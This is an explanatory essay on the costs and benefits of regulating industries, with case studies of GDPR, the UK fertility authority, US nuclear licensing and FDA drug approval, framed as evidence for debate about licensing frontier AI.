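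The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, is one of the best-studied recent examples of rules changing an industry. According to NBER's *Impacts of the European Union’s Data Protection Regulations* (2022), it required app developers to ask customers' permission before using their data for purposes such as targeted advertising, and to let them see, correct and erase it.

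*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared, and the number of new ones fell by half. A summary by ITIF (2022), an American technology think tank, puts the fall at 47.2%.

Many of the apps that disappeared had few users, so losing them did little harm. The fall in new apps matters more, because developers can't tell beforehand which apps will become popular, so fewer launches lead to fewer popular apps. Janßen and colleagues modeled what users want and when developers choose to launch, and estimated that GDPR will in the long run reduce the value users get from apps by about a third. This estimate leaves out whatever people gain from greater privacy, and the remaining apps did become less intrusive.

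In *Response* (2022), Oxford computer scientists Kollnig and Binns objected that the study had no control group and omitted a key variable, so it probably overestimated how many apps GDPR removed. A control group would be hard to find, since most apps in the store were available to Europeans. Google was also changing its own requirements. From August 2018, for example, it accepted new apps only if they were built for a recent version of Android. The large fall in new apps is well documented, but how much of it GDPR caused is uncertain. The estimated loss of a third of users' benefit also depends on the study's model.

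Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg examined more than 27,000 popular websites and counted the outside companies, such as advertising and analytics firms, that each site allowed to collect data on its visitors. A week after GDPR took effect, sites used 15% fewer of these companies for European visitors. A standard measure of concentration among the companies rose by 17%, because sites were more likely to drop small ones than Google or Facebook.

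Both changes had faded by the end of 2018, except among advertising companies, which regulators were watching most closely. Websites seem to have expected strict enforcement and relaxed when they saw little of it. A rule can therefore strengthen large companies even if they never asked for the rule. Google's gain would not count as capture under Carpenter and Moss's test, since nobody has shown that Google influenced the law to get it.

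Investors also reacted to GDPR. Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture capital deals in Europe and the United States, and found that the monthly number of European technology deals fell by about a quarter relative to American ones after the law took effect. The fall was larger for young companies and those that relied on data. This suggests that investors avoided the regulated uses, but the comparison cannot show how much of the money went to other projects and how much was not invested at all. The study also covers only the law's first months, when uncertainty was greatest.

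GDPR is an imperfect guide to a licensing body for frontier AI. It covers millions of organisations, most of them small, while a frontier regulator might deal with about ten. GDPR's harm to small companies is more relevant to broad AI laws such as Colorado's.

### Can a regulator help an industry grow?

People who distrust an activity may tolerate it if they trust the body that controls it. Burns and colleagues made this argument about nuclear power, but the usual example is the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which licenses fertility clinics and embryo research in the United Kingdom.

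The first baby conceived through in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which an egg is fertilised outside the body, was born in England in 1978. Many people found the technique disturbing, and research on embryos even more so. In 1984 a government committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended that Parliament allow research on embryos for up to 14 days after fertilisation, under a licensing authority. But in February 1985 the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 for a bill that would have stopped the research. The bill failed only because its opponents used up the time for debate.

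Later that year, the Medical Research Council and the obstetricians' professional body set up a voluntary licensing authority to show that control was possible. In April 1990 the Commons voted by 364 to 193 to let research continue under a statutory regulator. That regulator, the HFEA, began licensing in 1991. It is a crime to create a human embryo outside the body without a licence.

Parliament has since permitted more kinds of research and treatment. In 2001 it allowed embryo research on serious diseases, including work with stem cells. In 2015 it legalised mitochondrial donation, which uses part of a second woman's egg to keep a mother from passing on certain diseases, but the HFEA must approve each case. Doctors in Newcastle reported the first eight births in July 2025. British clinics performed about 77,000 IVF cycles in 2023, several times as many as in the early 1990s, and about 3%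 of babies born in the country were conceived this way.

It is hard to know how much of the swing in Parliament between 1985 and 1990 the regulator caused. The swing followed the creation of the voluntary authority, but scientists and patients also campaigned throughout those years. Days before the 1990 vote, doctors in London announced the first pregnancies from embryos screened to avoid inherited disease, which gave members a new reason to support research. Germany banned embryo research the same year, so a British ban was a realistic alternative.

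The evidence that IVF treatment itself needed a regulator is weak. The United States has no equivalent of the HFEA, yet about 2.6% of American babies born in 2023 were conceived through IVF. Better success rates, later parenthood and the price of treatment probably explain more of the growth of IVF in the UK and the United States than regulation does.

The HFEA also depends on the industry it regulates, because most of its income comes from a fee that clinics pay for each treatment. Its budget therefore grows as they do, which could give it a reason to favour growth, although the fee alone is not evidence of capture. In 2010 the government proposed abolishing the authority and dividing its work among other bodies. Most respondents to the consultation opposed the plan, and ministers dropped it in 2013.

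The case for the HFEA's influence is strongest for mitochondrial donation, a controversial technique that Parliament approved with an experienced regulator to control its use case by case. In the United States, Congress has barred the FDA since the end of 2015 from considering applications to create a pregnancy from an embryo with heritable genetic changes, which has kept mitochondrial donation out of American clinics. The FDA is one of the most powerful medical regulators in the world, but its strength did not persuade Congress to let it decide.

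## What did nuclear regulation cost in the United States?

Opponents of an AI regulator often point to American nuclear power as a warning. Regulation did make US reactors more expensive, especially when the rules changed while plants were under construction. But nobody has separated its share of the cost from the effects of poor management, high interest rates and weak demand. Nuclear power is also an imperfect example of a false alarm, because the accidents at Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011 showed that the danger was real. The American record is therefore mainly evidence of how large the benefits lost to a licensing system can become.

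### From promoter to regulator

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 with nuclear weapons as its first priority. *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025), the AI Now Institute's critique of recent nuclear reforms, recounts how Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954. From then on, the AEC had to both encourage the new industry and protect the public from it.

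The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted and regulated nuclear power, so it had a reason to play down the dangers of reactors. At public hearings in 1972, engineers from AEC-funded laboratories doubted whether emergency cooling systems would work, and critics accused the commission of ignoring the engineers. Congress split the AEC in 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over regulation in January 1975, and another agency, which later became part of the Department of Energy, took over research and promotion. The split removed a conflict of interest, but it left the NRC with much more reason to prevent accidents than to keep electricity cheap.

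Requirements were already growing by then. In 1971 a federal court ruled that the AEC had to assess each plant's environmental effects itself, and licensing almost stopped for about 18 months. Two months after the NRC opened, a worker looking for air leaks with a candle started a serious fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, which led to new fire protection rules.

The most important accident happened in March 1979 at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where minor equipment failures and operators' mistakes led to a partial meltdown. The NRC then demanded better operator training, more documentation of construction work and emergency plans for the surrounding area. Companies had to apply many of the new requirements to half-finished plants.

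### Why do radiation rules have no obvious stopping point?

Nobody can measure the harm from very small doses of radiation. Studies of atomic bomb survivors show that cancer rises in proportion to dose, down to about 10 rem. (A rem is a unit of dose. A chest X-ray delivers about 0.01 rem, and the average American receives about 0.3 rem a year from natural sources.) Under the linear no-threshold model, or LNT, regulators assume that the same proportion holds all the way down to zero:

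extra risk = *k* × dose

The NRC's guidance implies that *k* is about 0.058% per rem. If 10,000 people each receive 1 rem, the model predicts about six extra deaths. But about 2,000 of these people would die of cancer anyway, and chance alone could easily change that number by 40, so a study of this group could not detect the six extra deaths.

The other part of the system is the duty to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", or ALARA. *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* (Pappas, 2026) explains that a nuclear operator must stay below the legal limits and also keep trying to lower doses further. If every dose carries some risk, every reduction has some benefit, so the word "reasonably" is the only limit on how far an operator must go.

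That word can be a weak limit. The engineer Jack Devanney argues in *Why Nuclear Power Has Been a Flop* (2020) that whenever nuclear power becomes cheaper, regulators can reasonably ask for more protection, so it can never become much cheaper than its competitors. In a proposed rule in July 2026, the NRC itself said that companies and officials had often applied the standards "without a reasonable stopping point". Companies that feared punishment had come to use any available means of reducing a dose, whether or not it was worthwhile.

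ALARA can have a stopping point if the regulator sets a dollar value on avoided radiation. The NRC's guidance values each rem avoided at about $5,200, which is *k* multiplied by $9 million per life. At that value, extra shielding that spares workers a combined 2 rem would be worth buying for $10,000 but not for $50,000. According to the NRC, companies generally use a much higher value of their own.

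A good defence of the linear no-threshold (LNT) model is that nobody has found a better one. Guerra and Khlaaf point out that international scientific bodies have repeatedly reviewed the alternatives and kept it. The NRC also cites a 2020 analysis concluding that if a harmless dose exists, it is no higher than 1 rem, while workers may legally receive 5 rem a year.

The NRC defended ALARA as recently as 2021, when it rejected petitions to abolish the policy. It said that companies complied by making reasonable efforts and did not have to reach the lowest possible dose. The NRC changed its position in 2026 after a presidential order to reconsider the policy, so its new criticism is less persuasive than an independent finding would be. Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the NRC should improve ALARA instead of eliminating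 it.

The dose limits themselves did not keep getting stricter. An international advisory body recommended cutting the workers' limit from 5 rem a year to an average of 2, but the NRC declined to do so in 1991. Its staff later proposed a lower limit, but the commissioners rejected it. The growth came from the open-ended duty to keep improving, which suggests that a fixed limit is easier to hold steady than such a duty.

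ALARA is probably a small part of what regulation costs today. The NRC estimates that its proposal to remove ALARA and relax other radiation rules would save industry $9.53 million a year. Even if all of that went to the country's 94 or so operating reactors, the savings would be about $100,000 per reactor. The estimate doesn't include what companies have already spent on shielding and equipment because of ALARA.

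### Did reactor costs rise everywhere?

If nuclear power is inherently expensive, American regulators deserve less of the blame for its cost. In 2016, Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus tested whether it is by comparing countries. Their data covered 349 reactors in seven countries, or 58% of all those ever built, according to *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, a summary from the Breakthrough Institute, the pro-nuclear think tank where two of them worked. They compared "overnight costs", which exclude interest, as if each plant were built in one night.

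Costs rose much more slowly in several other countries than in the United States, and in South Korea they fell continuously. South Korea began by importing large reactors, and a single company designs, builds and runs its plants. Lovering and colleagues concluded that nuclear technology does not inherently become more expensive.

Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, objected that South Korea was the only one of the seven countries where costs appeared to fall in the modern era. Its figures came from the national nuclear company, and nobody had independently audited them. They also complained that Lovering and colleagues had not published their data, although the data can now be downloaded from the Breakthrough Institute's page.

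Leaving out interest was a more serious problem. In *Cost Overruns and Financial Risk in the Construction of Nuclear Power Reactors*, Gilbert, Sovacool and colleagues note that interest averages 46% of the upfront cost of an American reactor. They included interest in the costs of their own sample of 180 reactors in seven countries, and more than 97% of the projects went over budget. The average overrun was 117%, compared with 13% for plants that burn fuels such as coal and gas and 1% for solar farms.

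These criticisms weaken the claim that nuclear power is naturally cheap, but they do not explain why the United States did worse than other countries. Overruns in nearly every country suggest that large reactors are hard to build under any regulator. Costs rose unusually steeply in the United States, which suggests that something specific to the country made the problem worse. It need not have been the NRC, since American utilities also ordered many different designs and managed their projects separately.

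Interest also makes it impossible to attribute a single share of the cost to regulation. Suppose a company spends $1 billion on construction in equal yearly amounts. The table shows its total cost, including interest, when the plant opens.

| Construction time | Interest rate of 5% | Interest rate of 12% |
|---|---|---|
| 6 years | $1.17 billion | $1.46 billion |
| 12 years | $1.37 billion | $2.24 billion |

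Doubling the construction time alone adds $0.2 billion, and the higher interest rate alone adds $0.3 billion. Together they add almost $1.1 billion. American utilities faced both in the early 1980s, when banks' standard lending rate passed 20%. A regulatory delay in those years cost far more than the same delay would have in the 1960s, though the regulator did not set the interest rate.

### How much of the rise did regulation cause?

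Reactors under construction during the Three Mile Island accident provide some of the best evidence against the NRC. Using data from Lovering and colleagues, Pielke reports in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* that their median overnight cost was 2.8 times that of earlier plants, and that they took 2.2 times as long to build. Overnight cost excludes interest, so Pielke attributes the difference to rework and redesign. Some of the difference may instead reflect that these plants were built later, in an industry whose costs were already rising.

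Plant costs began rising long before the accident. They rose by 15 to 20% between March 1967 and March 1968, according to an AEC report cited in the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Costs*. Wages and materials accounted for about 6 percentage points of the increase, and higher interest and longer schedules added more.

Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) examined the causes in much more detail in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*. They first studied 107 American plants and found that costs more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled. Costs rose even as builders repeated each of the four most common standard designs, and for three of the four, the first plant was the cheapest.

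They then divided the cost of one standard type of plant into 61 parts and followed each from 1976 to 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineering services, supervision and temporary buildings, accounted for 72% of the increase. Regulation did not necessarily cause all of that, because a government database they used lists a mixture of causes: new safety rules, constant redesign, inflexible quality checks, low morale and managers' preoccupation with inspections. Many of these problems made one another worse.

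To separate the causes, Eash-Gates and colleagues studied the containment building, the steel and concrete shell that keeps radioactive material inside after an accident. Its direct cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They attributed the rise to:

- safety staff and inspectors interfering with construction work, about 30%;
- research and design changes, some of them for safety, about 30%;
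- other declines in workers' performance and similar on-site problems, about 40%.

Opponents and supporters of regulation can both misuse the 30% figure for interference. It leaves out safety rules that led to new designs, so regulation's full effect on this building could be larger. But the building's direct cost was only 3 to 4% of the cost of a whole plant, and assigning each change to a cause required judgement. The safest conclusion is that regulation was a major cause of rising costs but not the only one.

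Falling productivity also raised costs. Across the American construction industry, the material workers installed per hour fell by about 14% over the period studied, and in nuclear construction it fell five to six times faster. Nuclear productivity dropped sharply just after Three Mile Island, which suggests that the new rules contributed. Bad management also contributed. Skilled workers on nuclear sites were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, and in a survey at six plants, missing materials and tools accounted for 27% of the lost time.

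Growth in American electricity use also slowed, from about 7% a year until 1973 to less than half that rate afterwards, so utilities no longer needed many of the plants they had ordered. In the Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*, one of Lovering's co-authors says the United States stopped building reactors because the Three Mile Island accident raised costs. But Koomey and colleagues point out that 40% of cancellations came before the accident.

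### Did the NRC block every new reactor?

The NRC's record of letting companies build new plants varies with when they applied, though critics sometimes say that it has never let anyone build one, or did not until very recently.

| Reactors | What the NRC did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Construction permits from the AEC, before 1975 | Licensed the ones that utilities finished later | They make up most of today's reactors; the last one opened in 2016 |
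| Construction permits from the NRC, 1975–1978 | Approved construction, then operation | About 20 opened; utilities cancelled the others |
| 1979–2006 | Had no new orders to consider | Utilities finished or cancelled earlier projects |
| Applications for large reactors since 2007 | Had licensed 14 by 2018 | Two opened, companies abandoned two during construction, and ten were never started |

The claim is therefore false if it means that the NRC refused all new plants. American nuclear output more than doubled between Three Mile Island and 1990, according to figures from AEI, a conservative think tank. St. Lucie 2 in Florida, which opened in those years, took only six years to build after the NRC approved it in 1977.

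No reactor went from first application to operation entirely under the NRC until 2023, when the first of two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia began operating. The NRC had licensed both in 2012, four years after the application. Construction then took more than a decade, and the cost rose from an early estimate of $14 billion to about $35 billion.

Cheap gas is much of the reason utilities did not build reactors under the other licences. The average American gas price fell by more than two-thirds between 2008 and 2012 as companies learned to extract gas from shale, and utilities could no longer justify a reactor. They might still have built more if reactors had been cheaper, so regulation could also have contributed by raising costs.

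A regulator can also discourage companies from applying at all, and those companies do not appear in the table. NuScale, which designs small reactors, spent more than $500 million preparing its first design for NRC approval, which it received in 2023. That November, its first customers cancelled their project after the expected price of electricity rose. Licensing did not stop that project, but few start-ups could raise $500 million for an application.

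Safety rules could also give state and local governments a veto. After Three Mile Island, the NRC required emergency plans, and the county and state refused to take part in one for the Shoreham plant on Long Island, which cost about $5.5 billion. The NRC gave Shoreham a full licence in 1989, but by then its owner had agreed to close it before it sold any power commercially.

### How many people died because of fossil fuels?

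Coal and gas plants replaced some of the reactors that utilities never built, and their air pollution kills people. The highest estimates of these deaths rely on optimistic assumptions about how nuclear power would have developed. Lang (2017) assumes that the falling costs and accelerating construction of the 1960s had continued worldwide until 2015. Under that assumption, nuclear power would cost about a tenth of what it does and could have prevented up to 9.5 million deaths.

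Costs would probably not have fallen for so long. Koomey and colleagues argue that the early declines came from small demonstration reactors and from plants that manufacturers sold at a fixed price, which are weak evidence of what the large reactors that followed would cost. Lang's estimate is also global, so it cannot be the cost of American regulation.

If the United States had another 100 gigawatts of reactors, roughly doubling its fleet, and ran them 80% of the time, they would produce about 700 terawatt-hours a year. Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson estimated in 2007 that air pollution from European coal plants killed about 25 people per terawatt-hour, and pollution from gas plants about 3. At those rates, the extra reactors would save about 17,000 lives a year if they replaced coal, about 2,000 if they replaced gas, and none if demand was too low for anyone to build a plant.

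Estimates of the harm from air pollution usually assume that the harm is proportional to exposure, with no safe level. Many people who cite these estimates reject the same assumption for radiation. The assumption is better supported for air pollution, because researchers have found harm at the levels people breathe every day.

The economist Edson Severnini found more direct evidence in Tennessee. After safety concerns closed two large nuclear plants in 1985, coal plants replaced almost all of the lost electricity, and babies born in the most affected places weighed about 5% less on average. This is convincing evidence that losing nuclear power caused harm, but it is much clearer what replaced these existing plants than what was used in place of plants that were never built.

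A full accounting would also include the cost of any accidents that regulation prevented. Gilbert and colleagues cite estimates that Chernobyl cost $259 billion and Fukushima $166 billion. If American rules prevented even one accident of that size, they saved a large sum, but nobody can tell whether they prevented one.

### How the industry settled on one kind of reactor

The AEC's promotion of nuclear power may also have done lasting harm. Most of the world's reactors are light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to cool the fuel. In *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990), the economist Robin Cowan argued that they became dominant because of an early lead, and that other types might have turned out better.

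The US Navy chose light-water reactors for its submarines because they were compact. In the 1950s, the American government wanted a civilian plant quickly, partly to demonstrate its leadership to the world, and the Navy's technology was the most advanced. The Shippingport plant in Pennsylvania, which opened in 1957, used a design from the naval programme. Subsidies and experience then improved light-water reactors faster than their rivals. In 1969, France abandoned its own gas-cooled design in favour of light water.

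This is the path dependence that Pierson and Arthur described, and regulation reinforced it. AEC and NRC staff learned to assess light-water reactors and wrote detailed rules for them, so a company with a different design had to request exemptions or wait for new rules. The TerraPower reactor that received a permit in 2026 is cooled by liquid sodium.

Cowan could not prove that another type of reactor would have been cheaper, because nobody built enough of them to find out. Britain had a discouraging experience with one alternative, the advanced gas-cooled reactor, which it chose in the 1960s. The first one it ordered, Dungeness B, took more than 20 years to complete.

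### The reforms of 2024 to 2026

Congress and two presidents have recently tried to make the NRC faster. The ADVANCE Act, which passed in 2024 with large majorities from both parties, required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement to say that regulation should not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power. It also set deadlines for some applications and led the NRC to more than halve the hourly fees that developers of advanced reactors pay for reviews.

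President Trump went much further in May 2025. His executive order set a goal of increasing American nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts to 400 by 2050. It gave the NRC no more than 18 months to decide on a new reactor and required it to revise all of its regulations. According to AIP, which publishes science policy news, the order said that LNT and ALARA "lack sound scientific basis". The law firm Pillsbury reports that the Department of Energy dropped ALARA for its own sites in January 2026 without a direct replacement.

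The NRC has lost staff and independence during Trump's second term. In June 2025 Trump dismissed one of its commissioners, Christopher Hanson, and the *Financial Times* reported that almost 200 employees had left within months of the president's return to office. The White House now reviews the NRC's draft rules, as the agency acknowledged in a February 2026 letter.

In July 2026 the NRC proposed two major sets of changes. One is a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) says it may be the most consequential in a generation. The other would replace ALARA with specific duties that become stricter as doses approach the limits. The NRC did not do everything the president had suggested. It considered a threshold below which radiation would count as harmless, but found that the science did not support one, and it kept a linear model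 and the main dose limits.

In *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* (2026), the Union of Concerned Scientists accused the NRC of giving in to political pressure. Parts of the proposal would allow higher exposure. For example, the standard for a plant's radioactive emissions would rise from 10 to 25 millirem (thousandths of a rem) a year for a hypothetical person living at the plant's boundary. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told McDermott for *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (2026) that the changes only removed ambiguity. The NRC expected to finish the radiation rule within months.

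The NRC completed the first major rule under the order in October. Companies can now support their applications with test results from reactors that the Departments of Energy and War have approved, but must still meet the NRC's requirements (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing*, 2026). In November the NRC announced that its independent committee of safety experts would concentrate on new designs and other important safety questions (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026).

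Guerra and Khlaaf had objected to this approach a year earlier. They consider the 18-month deadline arbitrary, since some new designs have no safety record. They also think the Departments of Energy and Defense have a reason to favour speed, because both want more electricity for AI. The Department of Energy's pilot programme lets companies build test reactors without an NRC licence, then promises those designs a faster route to an NRC licence. This brings back part of the conflict of interest that Congress tried to end in 1974.

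Guerra and Khlaaf's warning about independence is stronger than their defence of the old rules. The NRC has admitted that companies spent far more on reducing radiation doses than its own guidance justified, which is a good reason for reform, whatever the president's motives. But a regulator that rewrites nearly all its rules while losing experienced staff may make mistakes, and Guerra and Khlaaf fear that an accident would permanently damage public trust in nuclear power.

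### Have looser rules revived construction?

It is too early to know whether Trump's order will increase nuclear output. American output was almost flat from 2006 to 2025, according to AEI's figures. Even if a company applied to build a reactor on the day of the order, received NRC approval in 18 months and finished construction in six years, the reactor would not produce electricity until late 2032. Permits will increase before output does, but they are a poor measure of success, since companies never used most of the licences the NRC granted after 2007.

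Licensing does not seem to be the only obstacle. The owners of V.C. Summer, a project in South Carolina, abandoned it in 2017 after spending $9 billion. Eash-Gates and colleagues found that workers there and at Vogtle installed concrete 8 to 13 times more slowly than the industry's planning guidelines assumed. Gaps in skills and training were one possible cause. The country had begun almost no reactors for three decades, so few people had built one.

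American suppliers had disappeared as well. Vogtle's reactor vessels came from South Korea. TerraPower planned to buy its special fuel from Russia, then the only commercial source. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the company announced a delay of at least two years.

Companies can rebuild some of this capacity if they have steady orders. Energy Department officials have said that the second new reactor at Vogtle cost about 20% less than the first, but much of the experience gained there will be lost if the workers move to other industries before another project begins. Removing an unnecessary rule ends the cost of complying with it, but the benefits it prevented may not arrive for years, because companies must first train workers and find suppliers again.

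## What did drug approval cost, and what did it save?

Drugs provide better evidence about approval regulation than reactors do, because companies have submitted thousands of them and several countries have reviewed the same ones. American regulation delayed useful drugs and probably prevented others, at a cost many times larger than the regulator's budget. Congress later removed much of the delay without abolishing the regulator. Untested medicines had killed people, so the system as a whole was not a false alarm, but officials can still raise a false alarm about a single drug by holding back one that is safe and useful.

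### Two laws that followed disasters

Under a 1906 law, the federal government could act against adulterated or mislabelled medicines only after they were on sale. *History of Food and Drug Regulation in the United States* (2004), by the economist Marc Law, describes how that changed. In 1937 a Tennessee company, Massengill, sold Elixir Sulfanilamide, an antibacterial drug dissolved in a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze. More than 100 people died. Earlier bills in Congress had not required approval before sale, but the law passed in 1938 required companies to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it. The agency had up to 180 days to refuse it.

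The next expansion began with a dispute about prices. From 1959, Senator Estes Kefauver held hearings on claims that companies were charging high prices for new drugs that worked no better than old ones. Congress might never have acted without thalidomide, a sedative that caused deformities in thousands of babies in Europe. The 1962 law required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. It also removed the 180-day limit and gave the FDA control over how companies tested drugs on people.

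The thalidomide case was a weak argument for requiring proof of effectiveness. The drug worked as a sedative, and the FDA had used its existing powers to keep it off the American market. Frances Kelsey, the FDA examiner responsible, was worried about nerve damage, and researchers in Europe discovered the birth defects. The Cato Institute (2024), a libertarian think tank, quotes two drug researchers who think even the 1962 rules would not have kept thalidomide out.

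President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal. An examiner who approved a useful drug a year sooner could not expect a medal, because nobody could identify the patients this had saved. In 1974 the head of the FDA, Alexander Schmidt, complained that he could not find a single case of Congress investigating the agency for failing to approve a drug, while hearings criticising its approvals were too frequent to count.

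### How many drugs did the 1962 law prevent?

Companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs with new active ingredients each year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, tried to work out how much of this fall the law had caused. He assumed that companies want more drugs on the market when prescription sales and spending on doctors rise, and that each year they close part of the gap:

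new drugs this year = *k* × (drugs companies want − drugs they already have)

Peltzman used data from 1948 to 1962 to estimate *k* at about two-thirds. He then used the formula to predict that companies would have introduced 41 new drugs a year after 1962 under the old law. This was about 25 more than they actually introduced, so he attributed the whole fall to the new law. A comparison with Britain supported him. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61, but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71.

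Losing these drugs mattered only if they worked. Peltzman reasoned that if companies had been misleading doctors before 1962, sales of new drugs would have fallen as doctors learned that the drugs didn't work as claimed. But the drugs had kept their market share four years after launch. He estimated that the law cost patients $300 million to $400 million a year in forgone benefits and saved them much less on useless drugs. Overall, the law was like a 5 to 10% tax on prescriptions. It added $7 million to $15 million to the FDA's annual budget, so the forgone benefit was at least twenty times the extra public spending.

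The economist Peter Temin objected in 1980 that much of the fall had happened before the law. The number of new drugs dropped from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before Congress acted. Peltzman's formula reproduces that drop, but he fitted it to only 15 years of data, and nobody can confirm the recovery it predicts. If companies had kept introducing 27 drugs a year without the law, then the law prevented about 11 a year instead of 25. Law reports that a later study by Steven Wiggins also found that the FDA's approval process had reduced the number of new drugs, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

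Using sales to measure a drug's value is a more serious weakness. Many patients recover without treatment, so neither they nor their doctors can easily tell whether a drug helped. When the FDA reviewed about 3,400 products from before 1962, it found more than 1,000 of them ineffective. Many of these combined older ingredients, and Peltzman left such combinations out of his main estimate. But his own check against the American Medical Association's ratings suggests that the law screened out some bad drugs. The association questioned whether 8 of 80 drugs from 1960–62 worked, compared with 2 of 94 from 1964–70. Peltzman thought the money wasted on such drugs was too small to change his conclusion.

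His estimate also covers only what the 1962 law added, so it is not evidence against the safety reviews that began in 1938. Those reviews are closer to what supporters of an AI regulator want.

### Did Americans get new drugs later?

According to Law, several studies published between 1975 and 1995 found that new medicines generally reached Europeans before Americans. The researcher Dale Gieringer estimated in 1985 that this delay had killed far more people than the FDA's extra caution had saved.

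Estimates of the harm from slow drug approval depend on which drugs they include. The pharmacologist William Wardell estimated that practolol, a heart drug sold in Britain, could save 10,000 American lives a year. But in 1975 its manufacturer withdrew the tablets because they had damaged some patients' eyes. Similar drugs did save lives, so slow approval harmed Americans with heart disease even though it protected them from practolol.

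### How did the FDA influence research?

Drug approval also changed how companies did research, an effect that a count of late or missing drugs does not include. In *Reputation and Power* (2010), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter argued that the FDA's power came from its reputation for protecting the public as well as from the law. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) explain in *An FDA for AI?* that companies care what the agency thinks of them because they earn most of their profit from their newest products, and so will soon need another approval. They therefore do more testing than they otherwise would and follow the methods that officials prefer. Most of the cost of approval regulation comes from these tests rather than from the final decision.

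In Peltzman's data, the important new drugs that companies introduced after 1962 were for markets almost twice as large, on average, as before. Companies can recover the cost of testing more easily when a drug has many buyers, so they have less reason to develop drugs for rare diseases. Congress tried to correct this in 1983 by offering tax credits and a period without competition to companies that developed such drugs.

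Large companies tend to get FDA approvals faster than small ones. This looks like capture, but Law reports Carpenter's finding that an agency concerned only with its reputation for safety might also favour large companies. Approval times also depended on the disease and on whether its patients had an organised interest group.

### What happened when companies began paying for reviews?

Unlike most people harmed by slow drug approval, people with AIDS knew which drugs they were waiting for. In October 1988, about a thousand protesters surrounded the FDA's headquarters. Over the following years, the agency introduced faster reviews for life-threatening diseases. In 1992 Congress began charging companies a fee for each application. The FDA had to spend the money on reviewing drugs, and it agreed to meet deadlines.

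Congress's auditors reported that the median approval time for ordinary new drugs fell from 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001. The FDA had been slower than European regulators, but of 190 new drugs that both approved between 2001 and 2010, the FDA approved 121 first.

In a 2002 study cited by Law, Mary Olson found that faster approval contributed to more adverse reactions to new drugs. Carpenter and several colleagues found in 2008 that drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. A well-known failure was Vioxx, a painkiller the FDA approved in 1999 after a six-month review. Its manufacturer withdrew it in 2004 because it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

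In 2008, the economist Tomas Philipson and his colleagues estimated that faster access under the fee system had saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that unsafe drugs had led to the loss of at most 56,000. The second figure includes all the harm from drugs that companies later withdrew, even harm the fee system didn't cause, but it leaves out harm from drugs that stayed on sale. On balance, the evidence suggests that the delays before 1992 were longer than safety required.

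Faster approval also makes it more important to keep studying a drug after it goes on sale, but the FDA has been weak at making companies do this. Carpenter and Ezell cite a review of drugs that the agency approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies.

The fees also made the agency more dependent on the companies it regulates. The AI Now Institute cites a 2022 estimate that fees pay for about 65% of the FDA's work. The agency negotiates the fees with the industry every five years and reports back on how it spends the money, which could give companies influence over its decisions.

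The FDA can act much faster in an emergency. In December 2020 it authorised the first Covid-19 vaccine three weeks after the manufacturer applied. *Peltzman Revisited*, a later study of the costs of FDA regulation, concludes that faster vaccine approval that year had "unprecedented net benefits".

Drug delays were easier to reverse than the decline of reactor construction because companies had kept developing drugs and still had the skills and factories. But the fees mainly shortened the final review. Companies still had to spend years on trials, and patients never benefited from the drugs that companies had abandoned.

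### Is the standard of proof too strict?

The FDA usually sets its threshold for evidence so that a useless drug would have only a 2.5% chance of passing its trial by luck. A stricter threshold lets fewer useless drugs through, but rejects more good ones unless the trial is larger. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated which threshold would do patients the least harm overall.

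Let *a* be the chance of approving a useless drug and *b* the chance of rejecting one that works. *S* is the harm a patient suffers from side effects, and *D* is the harm from the disease. If half of all candidate drugs work, then, leaving out harm during the trial itself,

expected harm per patient = ½ × (*a* × *S* + *b* × *D*)

In an earlier version of the study, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) measured harm on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is death. They set *S* at 0.07 for every drug and estimated *D* from American data on deaths and disability.

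| Disease | Harm from the disease (*D*) | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% |

In the 2015 version, the usual threshold was too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases and too lax for the other five. The published version gives similar ranges, with 23.9 to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

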